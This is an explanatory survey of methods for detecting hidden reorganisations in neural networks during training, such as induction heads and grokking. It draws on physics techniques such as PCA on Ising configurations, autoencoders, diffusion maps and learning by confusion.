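# Detecting unexpected structural changes in AI models during training without choosing behavioural metrics in advance

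## What does it mean to look for a change that nobody has defined in advance?

Change detection without predefined metrics is a family of methods for detecting when a neural network's inner workings reorganise during training, without first choosing a behaviour to measure. The ideas come from physicists, who used machine learning on raw data to locate transitions between states of matter, such as the point at which a heated magnet loses its magnetism, with little prior knowledge of which quantity to measure. Researchers now apply related methods to language models and other neural networks.

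Developers normally check a model with evaluations, each of which tests a named ability or tendency, such as arithmetic or a willingness to help with a crime. Somebody has to think of the ability, write the questions and decide what counts as success, so evaluations work for changes that somebody expected. They miss new behaviour that their questions don't cover. They also miss a change in how the model reaches its answers if the answers stay the same. Such a change can matter later, because two procedures that agree on every test question may still disagree on other inputs.

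### Equal scores, different workings

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) give a small example in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a twelve-hour dial. Their dial had 59 positions. About a third of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers around a circle, and the study concentrates on these. Some of them add the two numbers' angles, as a person reading a clock would. Others average the two points, which gives a midpoint inside the circle, and work out the answer from the "pizza slice" where the midpoint falls. Both kinds reach perfect accuracy. Which kind training produces depends on the network's width and on how much of its attention mechanism the experimenters leave switched on.

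A Pizza network's confidence in the right answer depends on how far apart the two inputs are, unlike a Clock network's, because two points on opposite sides of a circle have a midpoint near the centre, where the slices are hard to tell apart. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the number representations to three circles, one Pizza network's accuracy fell to 91.4%, while a Clock network's stayed at 100%.

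Researchers now dispute whether these are two algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, treat both as versions of one abstract procedure, in which each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates and the right answer is where the sets overlap. They allow that the low-level circuits may differ. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further. They downloaded a Clock and a Pizza network from the original study and examined the values entering the first layer of neurons after attention. In both networks, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed the same disc. Zhong and colleagues had based their distinction mainly on the output scores and their gradients, so the answer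 depends partly on which representation one compares.

The example is also limited because Zhong and colleagues compared networks they had trained separately. Finding a reorganisation within a single training run requires looking at that run's history.

### What a training run leaves behind

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps, each meant to lower the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's predictions are. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training.

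The most direct way to compare two checkpoints is to compare their weights. This needs no test inputs, but it can mislead, since networks with quite different weights can compute the same function. A researcher can also feed the same inputs to both checkpoints and compare their activations, the intermediate values that each network computes. A third option is to compare only their outputs. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so each checkpoint defines a probability distribution over texts, and a researcher can measure how much that distribution has changed.

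All of this requires access to the checkpoints. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, note that studies of how models change during training are rare for this reason. They used Pythia, a suite of 16 language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, whose checkpoints are public.

### Two known transitions

Transformers, the network design behind most language models, contain attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, the induction head finds the earlier A and raises the probability of B. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers through training and found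 that these heads form abruptly, in a window at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training data. The ordinary loss curve has only a small bump in this window, but the models became much better at using their context. The difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage rose from below 0.15 nats (a unit of information) to about 0.4, and stayed there for the rest of training. Models with a single layer, which cannot form induction heads, showed no such jump.

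Grokking is generalisation that happens long after memorisation. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of mathematical operations and held back part of each table. When they trained on half of the table for division modulo 97, accuracy on the training examples was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-back half took nearly a million steps to reach that level, and there was very little sign of generalisation in the first 100,000.

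Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, looked inside a network during such a delay. The network learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of all possible pairs. They first worked out the algorithm of the finished network, which turns numbers into rotations at five frequencies and combines them with trigonometric identities. They could then go back through training, delete those five frequencies from the network's outputs, and measure how much this raised the training loss. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the ordinary training and test losses both stayed flat, but the deletion raised the training loss by a growing amount because the network was moving from memorised answers to a general method. The test loss dropped only afterwards, while weight decay, a constant pressure towards small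 weights, was removing the rest of the memorised solution.

This is the clearest case of a hidden reorganisation within one run, but it also illustrates the difficulty, because people chose every measure. Power and colleagues were watching held-out accuracy. Olsson and colleagues scored attention heads for a circuit they already knew from earlier work. Nanda and colleagues could build their measures only after reverse-engineering the end result, and they write that this took significant manual effort and that the measures are specific to small networks on one task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, describes this as the usual order of work, in which researchers derive a progress measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. This approach only works once someone has found the mechanism.

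Olsson and colleagues ran one analysis that comes closer to a blind search. They recorded each checkpoint's loss on 10,000 individual tokens, then used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, to plot the path of training in two dimensions. The calculation doesn't refer to induction heads, yet the path turns sharply in the same window. But they had selected that window using the in-context learning score. The plot therefore shows that a generic method can detect a known change, but not that the method would have led someone to discover it.

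### What physicists mean by a transition

Physicists describe such problems using a control parameter and an order parameter. The control parameter is the quantity the experimenter varies, and the order parameter is a low-dimensional quantity whose value distinguishes the phases. For boiling water, temperature can serve as the control parameter and density as the order parameter, because density changes abruptly at the boiling point.

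The standard theoretical example is the two-dimensional Ising model, a simplified magnet made of a square grid of spins, each with the value +1 or −1. A pair of neighbouring spins contributes −J to the energy if the two agree and +J if they differ, where J is the strength of the coupling. At temperature T, measured in energy units, a configuration with energy E occurs with probability proportional to exp(−E/T). At low temperatures most spins have the same value, because agreement lowers the energy. At high temperatures the spins are disordered, because there are many more disordered configurations than ordered ones. The order parameter is the magnetisation, the average of all the spins.

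On an infinite grid, the change happens at exactly T = 2J/ln(1 + √2), or about 2.269 in units of the coupling J. In the exact solution, the size of the magnetisation is 0.91 at T = 2.0 and still 0.78 at T = 2.2, but it reaches zero at 2.269 and stays there at all higher temperatures. This is a phase transition in the strict sense, because it is a singularity, a point where some large-scale property stops being a smooth function of the control parameter.

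Singularities of this kind exist only in the limit of infinite size. On a finite grid, every average is a ratio of finite sums of smooth terms, so it is smooth too. The magnetisation curve bends over a range of temperatures, and the peaks that physicists use to locate the transition are slightly away from 2.269. In the Ising model, both finite-size effects, the width of the bend and the displacement of the peaks, shrink roughly in proportion to 1/L on a grid of L by L spins, so physicists can simulate several sizes and extrapolate to infinite size.

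A crossover is a change between two regimes that, unlike a phase transition, stays smooth however large the system becomes. At any single size, it can look like a transition. Arnold and colleagues found a probable case in a language model when they varied its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the generated text is. The output distribution of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model changed quickly around a temperature of 0.5. They saw such a change even in a basic model that draws each word independently, according to its overall frequency, and they concluded that "crossover" was perhaps the better description.

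For a system less familiar than a magnet, finding the order parameter is the hard part. It requires intuition and prior understanding. Physicists learned to automate this step, for instance by applying PCA to raw Ising configurations.

### From temperature to training step

In the analogy with training, the training step replaces temperature, and weights, activations or sampled texts replace spin configurations. The order parameter is whatever internal quantity would distinguish the network before a change from the network after it. There is some reason to hope that such quantities are simple. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied a minimal version of the induction task in a modified transformer. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the parameters, and found that three of those dimensions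 account for the emergence of the induction head. However, they were studying a mechanism that was already well known.

The analogy is weak in several places. A physicist who simulates the Ising model lets the system settle at each temperature, so the distribution of configurations depends only on the temperature and not on the order in which the temperatures are simulated. Training never settles in this way, so the weights at step 10,000 depend on the 9,999 steps before it.

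The physicist can also draw thousands of independent configurations at each temperature, whereas a large training run usually happens once and leaves a single set of weights per step, so there is no distribution of weights over runs to estimate. Anyone with a checkpoint can sample any number of texts from it. But neighbouring checkpoints are still strongly correlated, and if the model drifts steadily, any early stretch of training will differ from any later one, whether or not a structural change happened in between.

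Another problem is that a model has a fixed number of parameters during a training run, while a transition can be distinguished from a crossover only in the limit of infinite size. One could approach that limit by training a series of larger models, but they may not learn the same things in the same order.

Most researchers in machine learning therefore use the term "phase transition" loosely. Arnold and colleagues, for example, use it to mean a sudden shift in qualitative behaviour as a control parameter varies. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) write that the formal status of transitions during training "has remained elusive". They contrast these with transitions in Bayesian learning, where the control parameter is the number of training examples and theory defines what a jump is. As the examples accumulate,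 most of the probability can move suddenly from a simple solution with higher loss to a more complex one with lower loss. Chen and colleagues conjecture, on evidence from a very small network, that a Bayesian transition of this kind underlies each sudden change in ordinary training.

### The choices that remain

Looking for change "without predefined metrics" means searching without first naming a behaviour or skill. Every such search still requires choices. Someone must decide whether to compare weights, activations or outputs, and the Clock and Pizza dispute shows how much that choice can affect the conclusion. Someone must also pick a distance, a rule for turning two distributions or two sets of weights into one number, and these rules vary in how much emphasis they give to rare and common differences.

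The method also needs probe data, unless it works on weights alone. Arnold and colleagues found that different prompts gave different transition times for the same model. A change that affects only legal reasoning, for example, may not show up in a model's responses to generic prompts.

Which changes are detected also depends on the time scale of the comparison. When Arnold and colleagues compared single neighbouring checkpoints, they saw sharp peaks at three points in training. The peaks came from isolated checkpoints where the outputs changed severely and then almost immediately changed back. Averaging over six checkpoints on each side removed these outliers, and would presumably also hide a real change that was equally brief.

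These choices are much weaker commitments than a benchmark. A benchmark specifies the right answers in advance, and a badly chosen score can make a smooth underlying change look like a jump. But each choice still determines which changes a detector can detect.

### The hypothesis behind developmental interpretability

Developmental interpretability, a research programme proposed in 2023, studies how a network's structure forms during training, whereas most work on the mechanisms of networks examines the finished model. Its working hypothesis is that enough of this structure forms in transitions for researchers to organise their study around transitions. Its proponents do not claim that all structure forms this way, and they acknowledge that the link between Bayesian transitions and training is unproven.

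One argument for focusing on abrupt changes is that they pose a safety problem. Observers can extrapolate when a model changes slowly, and they have time to react, but extrapolation fails when the change is abrupt. A sympathetic objection is that the underlying mathematics might explain why networks generalise at all, with or without transitions, and that this would matter more than studying the transitions.

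In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested the hypothesis on two small transformers, one with about 3 million parameters and one with about 50,000. They divided training into stages using only a geometric property of the loss, then checked what had changed inside the models. Most of the stages coincided with recognisable changes in structure or behaviour, such as the formation of induction heads. They call this preliminary evidence.

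The grokking results fit the hypothesis poorly. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, test loss dropped abruptly, and any evaluation on held-out data would have caught that. But the general method formed gradually, over some 8,000 epochs, and no score revealed it. If important structure often forms this way, a detector built to find sudden changes will tend to miss it.

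## How did dimensionality reduction find order parameters in physics?

Dimensionality reduction replaces a long list of numbers with a shorter list that keeps most of the differences between samples. For a 40-by-40 Ising grid, the aim is to reduce 1,600 spins to one number, the magnetisation, without specifying in advance which quantity to look for.

### One component for the magnet

In *Discovering Phase Transitions with Unsupervised Learning*, Wang (2016) applied PCA to the two-dimensional Ising model. The data were 100 independent configurations at each of 14 temperatures, from 1.6 to 2.9 in units of the coupling J, a range that includes the critical temperature of 2.269. Each configuration was one row of +1s and −1s in a matrix X with 1,400 rows and one column per site. The matrix contained no temperatures and no information about which sites were neighbours.

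A direction w in these data is a list of one weight per site, and a configuration's position along w is the weighted sum of its spins. PCA finds the directions that solve XᵀXw = λw, where the eigenvalue λ is proportional to the variance along w. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives that direction's share of the total variance.

One eigenvalue was much larger than the rest, and its eigenvector had nearly equal weights at every site. An equally weighted sum of all the spins is proportional to the magnetisation, so PCA had recovered the order parameter.

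Wang then plotted every configuration by its first two components. The high-temperature configurations gathered around the origin, and the low-temperature ones formed two clusters on either side of it, one with mostly up spins and one with mostly down spins. The three clusters became more distinct as the grid grew from 20 by 20 to 80 by 80, and a rough calculation shows why. If the weights have unit length, a configuration's position along the first component is √N times its magnetisation per spin, where N is the number of sites. Independent random spins give positions with a spread of about 1 for any N, but a magnetisation of 0.9 per spin puts a configuration at 18 when N is 400 and at 72 when N is 6,400.

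A clustering algorithm can separate such groups without the temperatures, which Wang used only to check the result. Clustering the raw spin configurations would have been harder, because a clustering algorithm needs a measure of similarity, and it is unclear what the distance between two configurations should mean.

### Why one direction stands out

The result follows from a short piece of algebra. Suppose that half the samples are magnetised upwards and half downwards, so that each spin averages zero. Suppose also that two different spins have an average product of m², as they do if the magnetisation per spin is +m or −m and the spins otherwise vary independently. A spin multiplied by itself is always 1. The covariance matrix, which lists these average products for every pair of sites, is then

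C = (1 − m²)I + m²J,

where I is the identity matrix and J here stands for the matrix whose entries are all 1 (not the coupling). Multiplying J by a vector of N ones gives N times that vector, so the equal-weights direction has the eigenvalue (1 − m²) + Nm², or 1 + (N − 1)m². Multiplying J by any vector whose entries sum to zero gives zero, so the other N − 1 directions all have the eigenvalue 1 − m².

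With N = 100 and m = 0.8, the top eigenvalue is 64.36. The eigenvalues add up to 100, so this one direction carries about 64% of the variance, and each of the others carries 0.36%. With no order, m is zero and every direction carries 1%. On a larger grid, the top share stays close to m², while the other shares shrink towards zero. If the samples come from several temperatures, the average of m² over all the samples replaces m². With equal numbers of ordered samples (m = 0.8) and disordered ones, one direction still carries about 33% of the variance.

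Real Ising spins also correlate with their neighbours, which adds weaker components. Hu, Singh and Scalettar (2017), in *Discovering Phases, Phase Transitions and Crossovers through Unsupervised Machine Learning*, repeated the analysis with 400,000 configurations and found that the second component is a pattern of long waves across the grid. Its average magnitude peaks near the transition. They measured the peak on grids of several sizes and extrapolated to infinite size to estimate a critical temperature of 2.278 ± 0.015, close to the exact value of 2.269.

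The algebra also shows that a dominant component appears even if every sample comes from the same low temperature, so it is a sign of order and not of a transition. Finding a transition requires tracking how the component varies across the temperature sweep. Wang and Zhai (2017), in *Unsupervised Learning of Frustrated Classical Spin Models I*, did this for the XY model, in which each spin is an arrow that can point in any direction in a plane. (This is Ce Wang, not the Lei Wang of the Ising study.) They ran PCA separately at each temperature and divided the leading eigenvalues by the number of sites. Below the transition temperature, the result hardly depended on lattice size, while above it the result fell quickly as the lattice grew.

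*Explaining the Machine Learning Solution of the Ising Model* (Alamino, 2024) gives a different account of why PCA works. It splits the variance of the magnetisation into variance between temperatures and variance within each temperature, and argues that the first dominates, so PCA also identifies temperature as the control parameter. The variance between temperatures does dominate if all the ordered samples are magnetised the same way. If up and down are equally common, the average magnetisation is zero at every temperature, and the variance comes from the contrast between up and down samples at the same temperature. Alamino also says that using equal numbers of samples per temperature is essential. In the simple algebra above, unequal numbers would change the size of the leading component but not its direction. In a system with several competing patterns, they could change which pattern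 comes first.

### A quantity Wang had not known

Magnetisation was the expected order parameter, but Wang also ran a harder test on an Ising model in which exactly half the spins are always up. Its magnetisation is zero at every temperature, so it cannot distinguish the phases. The model describes particles on a lattice, with up spins marking occupied sites. At low temperatures the particles collect in one broad band that wraps around the grid, either horizontally or vertically. The band dissolves above the same critical temperature as before.

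PCA now gave four large components instead of one. Their weights were waves with one crest and one trough across the grid, two running horizontally and two vertically. Each direction needs both a sine and a cosine because the band can sit anywhere, and a mixture of the two can represent a wave in any position.

None of the four is an order parameter by itself, because each is zero when a band is in the wrong position. Wang plotted the components against one another and saw that the low-temperature samples surrounded the high-temperature ones in roughly circular clouds, so Wang squared the four components and added them up. The sum separated the phases. Written in terms of spins, it is a structure factor, which measures how strongly a wave of a given length is present in a configuration. Wang reports not having known this quantity before the analysis.

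This is the best example in this early work of PCA leading a physicist to an unfamiliar order parameter. But PCA supplied only the four wave patterns, and a person had to look at the plots, recognise the circles, choose to sum the squares and work out what the sum meant. This is feasible with four components, but it would be much harder with forty, or with components whose weights don't form a recognisable picture.

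### Autoencoders and reconstruction error

PCA can only form weighted sums, while an autoencoder is a neural network that can also learn nonlinear summaries. Its encoder compresses each sample into a few numbers called latent variables, and its decoder produces an approximate copy of the sample from them. Training reduces the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the sample and this copy. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder produces a probability distribution for each latent variable instead of a fixed value, and training also penalizes distributions that differ from a standard bell curve.

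Wetzel (2017), in *Unsupervised learning of phase transitions*, compared PCA, kernel PCA (a nonlinear extension), and traditional and variational autoencoders on 28-by-28 Ising grids. After training on 50,000 configurations, the variational autoencoder's single latent variable varied almost linearly with the magnetisation. The variational autoencoder also worked on the antiferromagnet, where neighbouring spins prefer to be opposite and the order parameter is a checkerboard pattern. On the ordinary Ising model, however, PCA was slightly more accurate than the variational autoencoder, and the traditional autoencoder was inaccurate.

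The more useful idea was to treat the reconstruction error itself as a signal. One number predicts most of the spins in an ordered configuration, but in a disordered one each spin is largely random, so no short summary can reconstruct them well. In the covariance example, keeping only the top PCA component leaves about 36% of the variance unexplained when m = 0.8 and 99% when there is no order. Wetzel found that the average error changed steeply near the critical temperature and proposed it as a "universal" indicator, because one can plot it without knowing what the latent variables mean.

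The reconstruction error is universal in the sense that anyone can compute it for any system. But it measures how compressible the samples are, which can also change gradually or for uninteresting reasons. The method also involves choices. Wetzel found the number of latent variables by experiment, because there was no theory to determine it, and adjusted the balance between the reconstruction error and the penalty for each problem.

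### A signal without an order parameter

*Machine Learning of Explicit Order Parameters* (Wetzel and Scherzer, 2017) applied the same idea to SU(2) lattice gauge theory, a simplified version of the theory of the force that binds quarks. Each link between neighbouring lattice points carries a small matrix described by four numbers. The control parameter is a coupling strength, β, and the order parameter is the Polyakov loop, which is computed by multiplying the matrices along a path that wraps around the time direction. Their lattice was only two steps long in that direction, so the loop is a sum of products of pairs of numbers, which a weighted sum of single numbers cannot reproduce.

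PCA with two components nevertheless located the transition roughly. Both the reconstruction error and the size of the components indicated a change at β between 1.8 and 2.2, while a direct calculation put the transition at 1.880 ± 0.025. The components themselves did not correlate with the Polyakov loop, the quantity that defines the transition.

Wetzel and Scherzer needed a second procedure, which used labels, to learn what had changed. They trained a neural network to distinguish samples at the low end of the β range from samples at the high end. They reduced the patch of lattice that the network could use at once until it failed, which showed how large a patch it needed. They then fitted a 561-term formula to the output of a network trained on patches of that size. Four terms dominated, and together they make up the Polyakov loop.

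Sampling bias may have contributed to the original signal that PCA detected. Wetzel and Scherzer acknowledge that starting all the simulations from the same configuration biased the samples at large β. They also argue that autoencoders are "doomed to fail" on this problem because many different sets of link matrices describe the same physical state, so the decoder has no unique target to rebuild.

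### Order that cancels out

PCA remains popular because it is fast and easy to interpret. *Unsupervised Machine Learning Phase Classification for Falicov-Kimball Model* (2024) used it for those reasons, but noted that linear methods struggle with complex, nonlinear kinds of order. PCA can struggle even with some small changes to the Ising model. In *Phase diagram study of a two-dimensional frustrated antiferromagnet via unsupervised machine learning* (2021), it separated the low-temperature configurations of an ordinary antiferromagnet into two tight clusters, but failed when competing interactions between more distant spins were added.

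Hu and colleagues found a simple case in which PCA misses order altogether. In their model, each site is either empty (0) or occupied by a spin of +1 or −1, and two occupied neighbours raise the energy. As the temperature falls, occupied sites become surrounded by empty ones, forming checkerboard patches. But the signs of the spins remain random, so the average product of any two different spins is zero. This has the same effect on the covariance matrix as m² = 0. PCA on the raw values found no dominant component, and samples from different temperatures were completely mixed.

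When Hu and colleagues squared every value before applying PCA, so that +1 and −1 both became 1, dominant components appeared. The first corresponded to the total number of occupied sites, which falls from two thirds of the lattice at high temperature to less than half at low temperature. The checkerboard pattern came second, although it changed more in relative terms. PCA ranks patterns by variance, so the physically interesting pattern may not come first.

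The XY model has a similar problem. Its Kosterlitz–Thouless transition occurs at a temperature of about 0.89 in units of the coupling. It involves vortices, points around which the arrows make a full turn, and antivortices, around which they turn the other way. Vortices and antivortices are bound in pairs below the transition and separate above it. When Hu and colleagues gave PCA the raw arrow directions, it found the overall alignment of the finite sample, which does change near the transition, but nothing about vortices. They then computed the vortices themselves and gave PCA a map of +1s, 0s and −1s. PCA still found no dominant component, because vortices and antivortices cancelled. A component that tracked the number of vortices appeared only when they ignored the sign. Someone who didn't already know about vortices would have had no reason to take either step.

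Hu and colleagues also suggest that the plots can distinguish a crossover from a transition. In the model with empty sites, the squared data moved gradually from high to low temperature without splitting into branches, and conventional simulations confirmed that there was no transition. But the unsigned vortex data from the XY model also looked like a crossover, even though that model has a transition. A plot without branches is therefore weak evidence that a change is only a crossover.

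### Strong patterns with no bearing on the transition

In experimental data, unlike simulated data, effects other than the physics being studied can dominate. *Unsupervised machine learning of topological phase transitions from experimental data* (Käming, Dawid and colleagues, 2021) used 10,436 images of ultracold potassium atoms in a lattice made of laser light. Shaking the lattice at different frequencies and in different patterns produces different topological phases. Each phase is identified by a whole number, here 0, 1 or −1, that describes the system as a whole and that no local measurement reveals.

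Their autoencoder, with two latent variables, mostly learned the micromotion, the atoms' regular back-and-forth movement in time with the shaking. This movement is unrelated to the system's phase, so the researchers trained a second autoencoder on 63,050 pairs of images to convert every image to the same moment of the movement. After this correction, when they analysed one shaking pattern at a time, the latent variables formed three clusters, and the boundaries agreed well with theory.

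PCA did less well even on the corrected images. Some components had sharp minima at the expected transitions, but PCA also produced features unrelated to any transition, such as a strong dependence on the shaking pattern in regions where the phase stayed the same. Käming and colleagues concluded that PCA gave no clear recipe for finding the transitions, particularly because nothing indicated which components to examine. One can pick out the right components by comparing them with the theoretical boundaries, but an unknown system has no such boundaries to compare against.

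The researchers recovered the full phase diagram by combining methods. For anomaly detection, they trained an autoencoder on images from one region of the diagram and looked for other regions where its reconstruction error was higher. This separated low, intermediate and high frequencies, but not the phases numbered 1 and −1. To separate those, they also analysed which training images most influenced a classifier's predictions. The review *Machine learning applications in cold atom quantum simulators* (2025) describes the combined result as "fully unsupervised". No algorithm received phase labels, but the researchers knew that micromotion was irrelevant and had recorded its timing for each image. Without that knowledge, the most prominent pattern in the data would have been micromotion rather than the phases.

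### What kernels repair

Kernel PCA avoids the restriction to weighted sums by applying PCA to nonlinear combinations of the original numbers, without listing them all. It uses a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two samples. With the quadratic kernel k(x, y) = (x·y)², it is equivalent to running PCA on all products of pairs of numbers. A 36-by-36 lattice of arrows has 2,592 numbers and about 3.4 million such products, but the calculation uses only the similarity of each pair of samples.

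Wang and Zhai (2018), in *Machine Learning of Frustrated Classical Spin Models. II. Kernel Principal Component Analysis*, used this kernel on the XY model on a triangular lattice. At low temperatures, the arrows around each triangle turn either clockwise or anticlockwise. Their earlier linear PCA produced four components in which the two cases looked different, but none gave the direction of turning. The leading component of kernel PCA gave it directly. Its values had a single peak at zero at high temperatures and two symmetrical peaks at low temperatures. In a simplified three-site version of the model, this component equals sin(θ_A − θ_B) + sin(θ_B − θ_C) + sin(θ_C − θ_A), where the θs are the angles of the three arrows, which is the textbook definition of the order.

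The quadratic kernel works here because the order parameter is made of products of pairs. A researcher who doesn't know the order parameter has to guess the kernel, and order that depends on triple products would require a different one. Wang and Zhai write that unsupervised methods of this kind can hardly capture the Kosterlitz–Thouless transition, because a vortex is not a local property of the spins. Learning by confusion also has trouble with this transition.

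### Diffusion maps and their settings

Diffusion maps group samples by whether a chain of small steps connects them. *Identifying topological order via unsupervised machine learning* (Rodriguez-Nieva and Scheurer, 2018) explains the idea with a ring of arrows, whose winding number is how many full turns the arrows make as one goes round the ring. Two rings with the same winding number can be as far apart, arrow by arrow, as two rings with different ones, so methods that rely on direct distance fail to group rings by winding number. But a chain of small deformations can connect two rings only if their winding numbers are equal.

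The method first gives each pair of samples a similarity that falls off rapidly with distance, exp(−d²/2Nε), where d is the distance and N is the number of spins. It then rescales the similarities into the probabilities of a random walk from sample to sample, where ε sets how far a single step can reach. If the samples fall into n groups with almost no steps between them, the probability matrix has n eigenvalues very close to 1. Counting these eigenvalues gives the number of groups, and their eigenvectors show which samples belong to which group.

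On 32-by-32 XY lattices, Rodriguez-Nieva and Scheurer found five groups at temperatures of 0.3 and 0.6 and only one at 1.0. They placed the transition at 0.90 ± 0.05, in agreement with the known value, using raw arrow directions and no vortex maps. This is a real advance on PCA, but they had built the data set from five winding sectors with 500 samples each, and they located the transition by finding where those five groups merged. An ordinary low-temperature simulation would probably have stayed in one sector, and the method would then have found one group on both sides of the transition. Rodriguez-Nieva and Scheurer therefore needed to know that winding numbers matter to choose the samples, even though they did not give winding numbers to the algorithm.

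The step length ε must also be chosen. If it is too small, every sample forms its own group, and if it is too large, they all merge. Kuo and Dehghani (2021), in *Unsupervised Learning of Symmetry Protected Topological Phase Transitions*, applied diffusion maps to chains of 6 to 10 quantum particles and tried a range of ε values until the number of groups changed conspicuously along the sweep. They reproduced most of the known phase boundaries, although one was faint. This is a reasonable way to show that the method can work on a system with a known phase diagram. In an unknown system, it can produce false alarms, because adjusting ε until a change appears may show one where there is none.

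The measure of distance matters just as much. Teng, Sachdev and Scheurer (2023), in *Classifying topological neural network quantum states via diffusion maps*, used small neural networks to represent quantum states and compared the states through the networks' parameters. Different parameters can describe the same state, and they warn that the similarity measure must account for this. Otherwise, copies of a single state can look like separate groups. The weights of ordinary neural networks have the same redundancy. For instance, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the network's output.

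## How can deliberately wrong labels reveal where a transition lies?

Unlike PCA, autoencoders and diffusion maps, which work on the samples alone, learning by confusion uses the control parameter from the start. *Learning phase transitions by confusion* (Van Nieuwenburg, Liu and Huber, 2016) bases the method on supervised learning, in which a neural network learns from labelled examples. Nobody can supply the correct labels without knowing where the transition lies, so the method tries many labellings, nearly all of them partly wrong, to find the one a network learns best.

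The procedure is as follows:

1. Sample the system at many values of the control parameter, from a to b.
2. Choose a trial split c′ in this range. Label every sample from below the split 0 and every sample from above it 1.
3. Train a classifier to predict the label from the sample alone.
4. Record its accuracy, the share of samples it labels correctly.
5. Move the split and repeat with a new classifier.

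The result is a curve of accuracy against trial split. With one transition in the range, the curve ideally looks like a W, and its middle peak marks the transition. With no transition, it looks like a V.

### Where the W comes from

Suppose a sweep runs from 0 to 10, with samples spread evenly along it, and the system has a transition at 4. Suppose also that the network can distinguish the two phases perfectly but cannot distinguish samples within a phase. It must then give every sample in a phase the same label, and it makes the fewest errors by using the label most of them have.

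With the split at 4, the labels match the phases and the accuracy is 1. With the split at 3, the samples between 3 and 4 have the label 1, although they look just like those between 0 and 3, which have the label 0. This mismatch is the "confusion" in the method's name. The network labels the whole lower phase 0, so it gets a tenth of the data wrong and the accuracy is 0.9. A split at 2 cuts the lower phase in half, so the network gets 2/10 of the data wrong whichever label it gives that phase, and the accuracy is 0.8. A split at 7 cuts the upper phase in half, so the network gets 3/10 wrong and the accuracy is 0.7. At the two ends of the sweep, all the samples have the same label, so the accuracy is trivially 1.

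For a transition at c, the general formula is

P(c′) = 1 − min(c′ − a, |c − c′|, b − c′) / (b − a),

as Perera, McAllister and colleagues (2025) write in *Confusion-driven machine learning of structural phases of a flexible, magnetic Stockmayer polymer*. The 2016 preprint by van Nieuwenburg and colleagues divides by c − a instead for splits below the transition. That gives the accuracy within the lower phase only (0.5 for a split at 2), although their text defines it over the whole data set.

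If the data have no structure, the network can only give every sample the more common label, and accuracy falls to 0.5 at the midpoint.

| Trial split | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transition at 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
| No structure | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |

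The two curves differ only between 2 and 7, so only those splits provide evidence of a transition. At the transition, the W is above the V by 0.4, the smaller phase's share of the sweep. If the transition were at 0.5 instead of 4, the difference would be only 0.05, so the method can easily miss a transition near either end of a sweep.

Real phases overlap near a transition, which lowers and rounds the peak. The peak's exact position also depends on how the researcher spaces the samples. *Learning by Confusion Locates a Parametrization-Dependent Fisher Information Maximum* (Issa and Scalettar, 2026) shows that the peak follows the maximum of the Fisher information for the variable in which the samples are evenly spaced.

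### The original demonstrations

Van Nieuwenburg and colleagues first tested the method on the Kitaev chain, a model of quantum particles on a line. It has a topological transition at a chemical potential of −2t. The chemical potential controls the number of particles, and t is the strength of hopping between sites. They swept the chemical potential from −4t to 0 and obtained a W-shaped curve with its middle peak at −2t. PCA had already separated the two phases, so this test only showed that the method could work.

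The second demonstration used raw spin configurations from the two-dimensional Ising model. On a 10-by-10 grid, finite-size effects shifted the peak away from the exact transition temperature. On a 20-by-20 grid, the peak was at the right temperature.

The third was a chain of 12 quantum spins in a random magnetic field. The chain settles into thermal equilibrium when the disorder is weak, but strong disorder prevents this, an effect called many-body localisation. Earlier work had put the transition at a disorder strength of about 3J, where J is the coupling between neighbouring spins. The researchers generated 100,000 random fields at each disorder strength they tested, from J to 5J. Two principal components dominated the data, but a plot of them showed no clear clusters. Learning by confusion gave a W with its peak near 3J, revealing a change that PCA had not.

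As a simple null model, they also ran the procedure on random data with a fictitious control parameter. The middle peak disappeared, leaving a V, which shows that the procedure doesn't produce a W from just any data.

### What the researchers chose

For both quantum systems, the network's input was the entanglement spectrum, a list of numbers that describes how strongly one half of the chain is entangled with the other. Van Nieuwenburg and colleagues chose it because a full quantum state has exponentially many coefficients. They did not specify an order parameter, but they already knew that the spectrum differs between the phases. In the Kitaev chain, the spectrum's largest values come in equal pairs in one phase and not in the other, which they say is clear even to the human eye. For the disordered chain, they cite earlier work showing that the statistics of the spectrum change at the transition.

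They also write that the learning rate (the size of each training step) and the regularisation (a penalty on large weights) are essential for successful training. The learning rate was 0.075 for the Kitaev chain, 0.02 for the Ising model and 0.00000001 for the disordered chain. To check the result for the disordered chain, they repeated the training with several settings and measured each network's accuracy only on samples at its own trial split. Near 3J, the results depended least on the settings, which supports the original estimate.

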